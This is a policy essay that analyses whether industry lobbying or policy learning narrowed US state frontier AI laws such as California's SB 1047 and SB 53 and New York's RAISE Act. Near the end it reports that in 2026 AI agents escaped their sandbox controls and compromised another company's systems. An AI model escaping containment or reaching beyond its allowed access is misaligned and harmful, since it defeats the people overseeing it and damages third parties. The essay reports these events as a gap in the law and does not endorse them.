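Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that neither buying votes nor changing minds explains how lobbyists in Washington behave. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if they were trying to persuade anyone. The sums also look too small to buy much. One study they cite estimated that farm groups had won votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180.

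Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists mostly help their allies. A legislator cares about more issues than her staff has time for. A lobbyist who specializes in one issue can offer research, draft amendments and a count of likely votes. The legislator then gets more done per hour on that issue, so she spends more time on it, but her opinions don't change. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, because the help is no use to her unless she also does some work. If they are right, lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies, especially committee chairs and others who can get a lot done. Groups with no money for campaigns should also get access, because they can still supply expertise.

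This account explains the drafting of the AI bills better than their narrowing. Nonprofits co-sponsored both California bills, and their staff did much of the explaining. Anthropic's "technical assistance" on SB 53 fits too, since Anthropic ended up supporting the bill. But help from an ally can't explain why a legislator gives up a rule he wants to keep. To make him give it up, an opponent needs leverage over him or over someone who can stop his bill. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change what legislators want, but think the conditions for it are fairly uncommon.

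Lobbying also continues after a vote. In *Three Essays on Lobbying*, Hye Young You (2014) analyzed more than 630,000 federal lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012. Almost half of the lobbying on specific bills took place after Congress had passed them, when agencies were turning vague laws into detailed rules. New York's chapter amendments go further, because they give lobbyists a chance to change the law itself after both houses have voted. You's finding may apply more to the next few years, since New York's new AI office can write rules and companies therefore have a reason to lobby it. Companies have less to lobby for in California, where the attorney general lost the power to update SB 53's definition of a large developer.

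A third body of research concerns regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes industry-influenced policies that leave the public no worse off and harmful ones that industry didn't influence. The researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, as Wiener was introducing SB 1047. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, but most didn't think it had captured US policy yet.

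### Learning what works and learning what can pass

The rival account comes from research on how governments learn. *Policy Learning and Failure* (May, 1992) was an early attempt to separate learning about policy from learning about politics. *Fostering Policy Learning* (May, 1999) later divided policy learning into an instrumental form, roughly about what works, and a social form, about what is desirable. Biegelbauer (2016) describes political learning as learning about strategies for reaching a political goal.

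Legislators show instrumental learning when they replace a test nobody can run with a workable one, and social learning when they come to believe that public knowledge about AI matters more than punishing companies. Wiener could have learned in both ways between SB 1047 and SB 53, and also learned what Newsom would sign. His praise for the working group's report is consistent with social learning, but he had dropped liability before the group published anything.

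### What to look for

If pressure drove a cut, we would expect it to come while someone could still kill the bill, and the companies that benefit to have asked for it. The official reason may be vague or too weak to justify such a large cut, and the cut may well go against independent advice. We would also expect another state to be able to revive the rule in much the same form once the politics are friendlier.

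If policy learning drove the narrowing, each amendment should follow new evidence or a new argument and move the text toward expert advice. People with nothing to gain from the amendment should also support it, for reasons that match what it does. A rule that was unworkable should stay out of later laws or return with its fault fixed.

Political learning should follow a defeat. The sponsor leaves a rule out of the next bill, and nobody needs to ask for the change. Learning overlaps with pressure, because lobbying may have caused the defeat.

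The table applies these tests to eight provisions. Confidence refers to the explanation, since the printed texts leave little doubt about the edits themselves.

| Provision | Signs of pressure | Signs of learning | Better explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Most large AI companies fought SB 1047; Hochul insisted on California's text after companies had urged her to move closer to it | Wiener left the duty out after the veto, before the experts reported | Political learning in California; pressure, through the governor, in New York | Fairly high; medium |
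| Liability for damages | The Chamber of Commerce wanted users to bear it | Wiener advertised "No liability," though Anthropic had accepted some | Political learning | Fairly high |
| Deployment prohibition | As for the duty of care in New York | As for the duty of care in California | Political learning in California; pressure, through the governor, in New York | Fairly high; medium |
| Audits | California cut them late, against expert advice, and Illinois soon adopted them | Few qualified auditors existed | Pressure or fear of a veto in California; unknown in New York | Medium; low |
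| Incident trigger | Staff listed the cut among edits made for opponents | Experts had advised a short list of harms | Pressure | Low |
| Fines | Anthropic had asked for limits on fines before harm; New York cut its caps by 90 percent or more | SB 53's late edits raised the cap for minor violations | Pressure in SB 1047 and New York; unclear in SB 53 | Medium; low |
| Coverage | The revenue test rose fivefold late in the session | Experts accepted the aim of protecting startups | Mixed | Low |
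| Whistleblowers | One of SB 53's supporters said companies had pressed for narrower protection | Bores thought New York law already covered most of it | Pressure in California; policy learning in New York | Fairly high; low |

The removal of the duty of care and the deployment prohibition has a different explanation in each state because the evidence differs. In California, the two rules disappeared between SB 1047 and SB 53, when lobbyists had no bill text to edit. In New York, both houses had passed the rules before they were removed, and Gounardes publicly described the pressure.

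Audits are the case where pressure and learning are hardest to tell apart. Illinois required them less than a year after California deleted them, which suggests they were workable. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a different approach that California took in September 2026. A new law, SB 813, lets organizations that evaluate AI earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A legislature would do roughly this if it sincerely thought the field was too young and wanted to build up a supply of auditors before requiring anyone to hire them, but also if it expected companies to accept only voluntary audits.

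Voters don't seem to have demanded the cuts. The same paper cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent of Americans favored making independent safety standards mandatory for AI developers, even if that slowed development. Polls like this record quick answers to general questions. Few respondents will have had a view on details such as the rules for contractors, and that lack of attention is useful to lobbyists.

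### When a granted request proves little

Legislators can make a change that a company asked for without the company having caused it. The usual argument for industry influence overlooks this by treating the request and the resulting change as proof of cause. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator. It also cites studies of federal rulemaking that found at best weak links between what commenters request and what the final rules contain.

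A bill's sponsor may already agree with what a company requests. Anthropic asked for developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the final SB 1047 required it. But Wiener has promoted transparency ever since, so he may well have needed no persuading. Even if Anthropic did win this change, it would be odd evidence of dilution, because it made the bill stronger.

Companies wanted New York to move closer to SB 53, and Governor Hochul demanded it. They may have convinced her, but she had other reasons to copy California, such as the risk of a federal challenge, and may have already made up her mind when they lobbied her.

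An industry request may also be right on its merits. SB 1047's shutdown duty, read literally, covered copies of a model on other people's computers, which a developer cannot switch off. Open-source developers had an interest in pointing this out, but any careful reader could have found the same fault, and Wiener would have had good reason to fix it even if no company had objected.

Some evidence is better than a matching request. The best is testimony from someone who gains nothing by giving it, such as Sunny Gandhi's remark that companies had pressed Wiener's team over whistleblowers. Gounardes's account of pressure from venture capitalists is also useful, though a sponsor who has lost a fight has some reason to describe his opponents as powerful. Anthropic proposed a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and the final SB 1047 contained one. A match on such an unusual detail makes a connection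 more likely than a general resemblance would, although others may have been discussing the same figure.

Companies can influence a bill without asking for changes. Wiener never put liability in SB 53, so no company had to ask him to take it out. Wei and colleagues include this sort of influence in agenda-setting, which means shaping what people discuss and which options they take seriously. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 of their 17 interviews, more than any other. It also leaves the least evidence, since there is no request or deleted text to find.

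The broader research on AI companies has the same difficulty. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps how AI companies influence regulation. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major AI events and likened the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. This is good evidence that companies use these methods, but it can't show how a particular clause would have read without them.

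### Requests that succeeded a year late

In 2024, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's fifteen requests on SB 1047. That figure is a poor measure of the company's influence, partly because a negotiator who wants five things may ask for fifteen. Anthropic came to think the bill was probably worthwhile after getting much less than it had asked for.

The count also stops too early to include SB 53. Anthropic wanted 15 days to report incidents, and SB 53 allows that, where SB 1047 had kept a 72-hour deadline. SB 53 also lacks the identity checks on cloud customers that SB 1047 kept. The enacted SB 53 doesn't protect contractors who report dangers, a protection SB 1047 retained against Anthropic's wishes. Even the basic design of SB 53 resembles what Anthropic proposed in 2024. Companies write their own frameworks, and before any harm occurs the state mainly punishes them for ignoring those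 frameworks or lying about them.

This could mean that Anthropic's arguments succeeded a year late, but Wiener may also have dropped the cloud checks because he was making the whole bill lighter. SB 53 also left out shared liability after a catastrophe, the part of the 2024 proposal that would have cost Anthropic the most. If Anthropic designed the law, it had either changed its mind about liability or never wanted it very much. A simpler explanation is that Wiener wanted a bill that few people would oppose, and a detailed proposal from a company willing to accept some regulation was a convenient guide.

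Legislators, too, can ask for more than they expect to get. The privacy committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, and another committee apparently removed them in August. If Wiener accepted strict provisions partly to have something to trade away, comparing the final law with the July text exaggerates what he lost. There is no evidence that he did this, but the tactic is common enough that the strictest version of a bill isn't always the one its author expected to pass.

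### Companies that want different things

"Industry" is also too broad a word for most of these disputes. Anthropic and the Chamber of Commerce took nearly opposite positions on liability in 2024. In 2026, Anthropic praised the Massachusetts proposal that OpenAI and Google opposed. An investor in hundreds of startups worries about different rules than a company that sells one frontier model does.

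Economists have long suspected that large companies like regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a specific technology tend to benefit established companies, because those companies are best organized to shape them. The frontier AI laws fit this theory badly. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which makes them a poor barrier against startups. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

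A large company might still gain from a law that requires what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want such a law because it costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Anthropic gave a public-spirited version of this reason when it endorsed SB 53. But such a law is unlikely to require precautions that the leading companies don't already take.

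Trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to a congressional staffer interviewed for the same study. Wei and colleagues also say that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. A company that writes a letter supporting a bill may therefore still be using its money and staff to oppose regulation elsewhere.

### Self-interested and true

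Companies know more than legislators about how their models work, and they choose what to share. The former staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent people who had been senior officials fighting cybercrime. They gave lawmakers "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company, without saying which was which.

An argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that the Constitution stops states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. It appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, which spent heavily against these bills, and it singles out proposals in California and New York. The firm's investments are a reason to check the argument carefully, but a judge would have to decide it on the law.

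One way to tell learning from pressure is to check whether anyone without a stake agreed with the critics. Senate staff agreed with the trade associations that SB 1047's rules on guidance were too vague. Assembly staff later accepted part of the catch-22 argument, but responded by making the bill stricter. That looks like policy learning, since the staff took the criticism seriously without adopting the remedy the critics wanted.

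Companies may also provide less evidence than people assume. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues also found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through written comments alone, though private meetings with a senator's staff may work differently.

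Pressure and learning are also hard to separate because industry can influence what legislators learn. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and some forms of regulation came across as infeasible or even anti-American. A senator who left those hearings convinced that licensing AI developers could never work would have learned this from people who stood to benefit from that belief. California's legislature was somewhat better protected because its committee staff wrote long analyses and often rejected the industry's claims. But there was no published analysis to check the claims made in Wiener's private talks with companies and the governor's office.

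### Amending and blocking

Legislators diluted SB 1047, and Newsom still vetoed it. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz among those who lobbied against it. Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto it, complaining that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener said it was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his state bills.

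The New Republic concludes by the same three-step argument that the letter "worked," but the letter's reasons don't match Newsom's well. His veto message mostly criticized the bill's criteria for which models to cover. The letter may still have mattered by showing him that a veto would have support within his own party.

The amendments to SB 1047 had little lasting effect. The most important one allowed most fines only once someone had been hurt or was in imminent danger, and SB 53 dropped that condition. The veto affected SB 53 much more, because it changed what Wiener thought he could get signed.

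Suppose a senator values a strong law at 100, a weak law at 60 and no law at zero. He thinks the governor is 90 percent likely to sign the weak bill, so its expected value to him is 54. He should choose the weak bill if he thinks the strong one has less than a 54 percent chance of being signed. If his estimate is 70 percent, he keeps the strong bill. A veto of his last bill, or a well-funded campaign aimed at the governor, might lower that estimate to 40 percent, and he would then weaken the bill himself even though nobody had proposed an amendment.

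A company's request for amendments therefore carries more weight when the sponsor fears a veto. The clearest example is New York, where Hochul threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused her rewrite. Opponents also risk little by accepting concessions and continuing to oppose the bill, as the Chamber of Commerce did in both years. Wiener got more for his concessions on SB 53, when he negotiated with the governor's administration, which could deliver a signature.

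California lost the reasonable care duty, damages and the deployment prohibition because of the veto of SB 1047 and the fear of another veto. The late edits to SB 53 removed fewer duties, but they are now law, and New York and Illinois copied many of them.

Federal preemption can also block state laws, and it can override all of them at once. After the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a defense bill and failed again. Wiener compared the idea to *Night of the Living Dead* because it "keeps coming back." It returned in 2026 in the proposed Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. A company that expects Congress to override a state law also has less reason to compromise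 over its wording.

### A chatbot law that kept liability

*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a change in OpenAI's approach to state laws between 2025 and 2026, from trying to stop them to helping write them. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It requires chatbot companies to provide crisis support, age verification and parental controls, and to report incidents.

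Newsom signed the law in September 2026 after what one source called "intense negotiation" with OpenAI. OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic negotiated an exemption on the ground that it doesn't allow users under 18. That argument is reasonable unless the age limit fails to keep minors out, which would make the exemption a loophole. Companies have sought exemptions elsewhere too. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, reported that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules that would exempt some of their key products.

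Yet Adam's Law makes companies liable if they fail to take "reasonable measures" against several kinds of harmful output, a duty close to the reasonable care standard that Wiener left out of SB 53. Newsom signed the law and OpenAI said it was happy to support it, so neither objected to every duty of this kind. Two of the legislators who wrote it, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, had also handled SB 1047 as committee chairs, so legislators hadn't simply become unwilling to impose such duties.

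One likely difference is that chatbots had already hurt identifiable people, whose families were suing. A company that faces lawsuits anyway gives up less by accepting a statutory duty, and a governor who vetoes the bill has to justify the veto to the parents. Frontier AI laws try to prevent disasters that haven't happened, so no victims can testify. Companies also risk more under those laws, because the damages after a mass-casualty event could be far larger. If this is right, liability disappeared from the frontier bills partly because the harm was hypothetical. The case weakens any claim that Newsom would never have accepted liability in SB 53 a year earlier, but it doesn't prove that he would have.

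*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how a California bill on training data required less detail as opposition grew. Developers first had to give "a description" of the data they used, then "a high-level summary," and later changes let them report general ranges instead of precise amounts. SB 53's rules on safety frameworks lost detail in much the same way. Companies can therefore keep bargaining after legislators remove liability from a bill, by asking to disclose less.

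### For and against the narrower laws

The best argument for the narrower bills is that they became law. SB 1047 had far stronger rules but never took effect, while SB 53 has required companies to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. During the debate over the RAISE Act, LawAI warned that if bills like it failed, the likely result was "worse law or no law at all." LawAI was defending the version that required appropriate safeguards, but someone who accepted its warning might also have accepted Hochul's cuts to save the rest of the bill.

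Disclosure can also change companies' behavior without the state deciding what is safe. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities law, which lets companies sell risky shares if they tell buyers about the risks. Insurers, journalists, business customers and courts can use the disclosed information to put pressure on a careless company.

George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center sees the California, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California supplied the disclosure rules, New York added an oversight office, and Illinois added audits. It thinks that together they are moving the US toward something comparable to the European Union's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that states and other countries are starting to agree on the broad outlines of frontier AI rules, though they still differ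 on definitions and on whom the rules should cover. A stricter first law might have been harder for other states to copy.

Securities law requires public companies to have independent auditors check their accounts, and it lets investors sue over false statements. SB 53 requires no audits and gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue. Investors also choose to take their risks, but someone killed in an epidemic caused by an AI-designed virus may never have bought anything from the company, so being a careful buyer wouldn't have protected them.

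The strongest criticism comes from events in the summer of 2026. LawAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute announced that AI agents had escaped the controls meant to contain them. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Mission Local article by Brandon Pho headlined "California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks."

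SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and a break-in at a software company usually causes neither. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader rule, which would probably have covered an AI system that escapes its developer and breaks into another company. That version would have been in force by July 2026 if legislators hadn't replaced it.

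The companies announced these failures anyway, so a stricter reporting rule might not have revealed much more about them. It would have mattered most for a company that had a similar failure and kept quiet.
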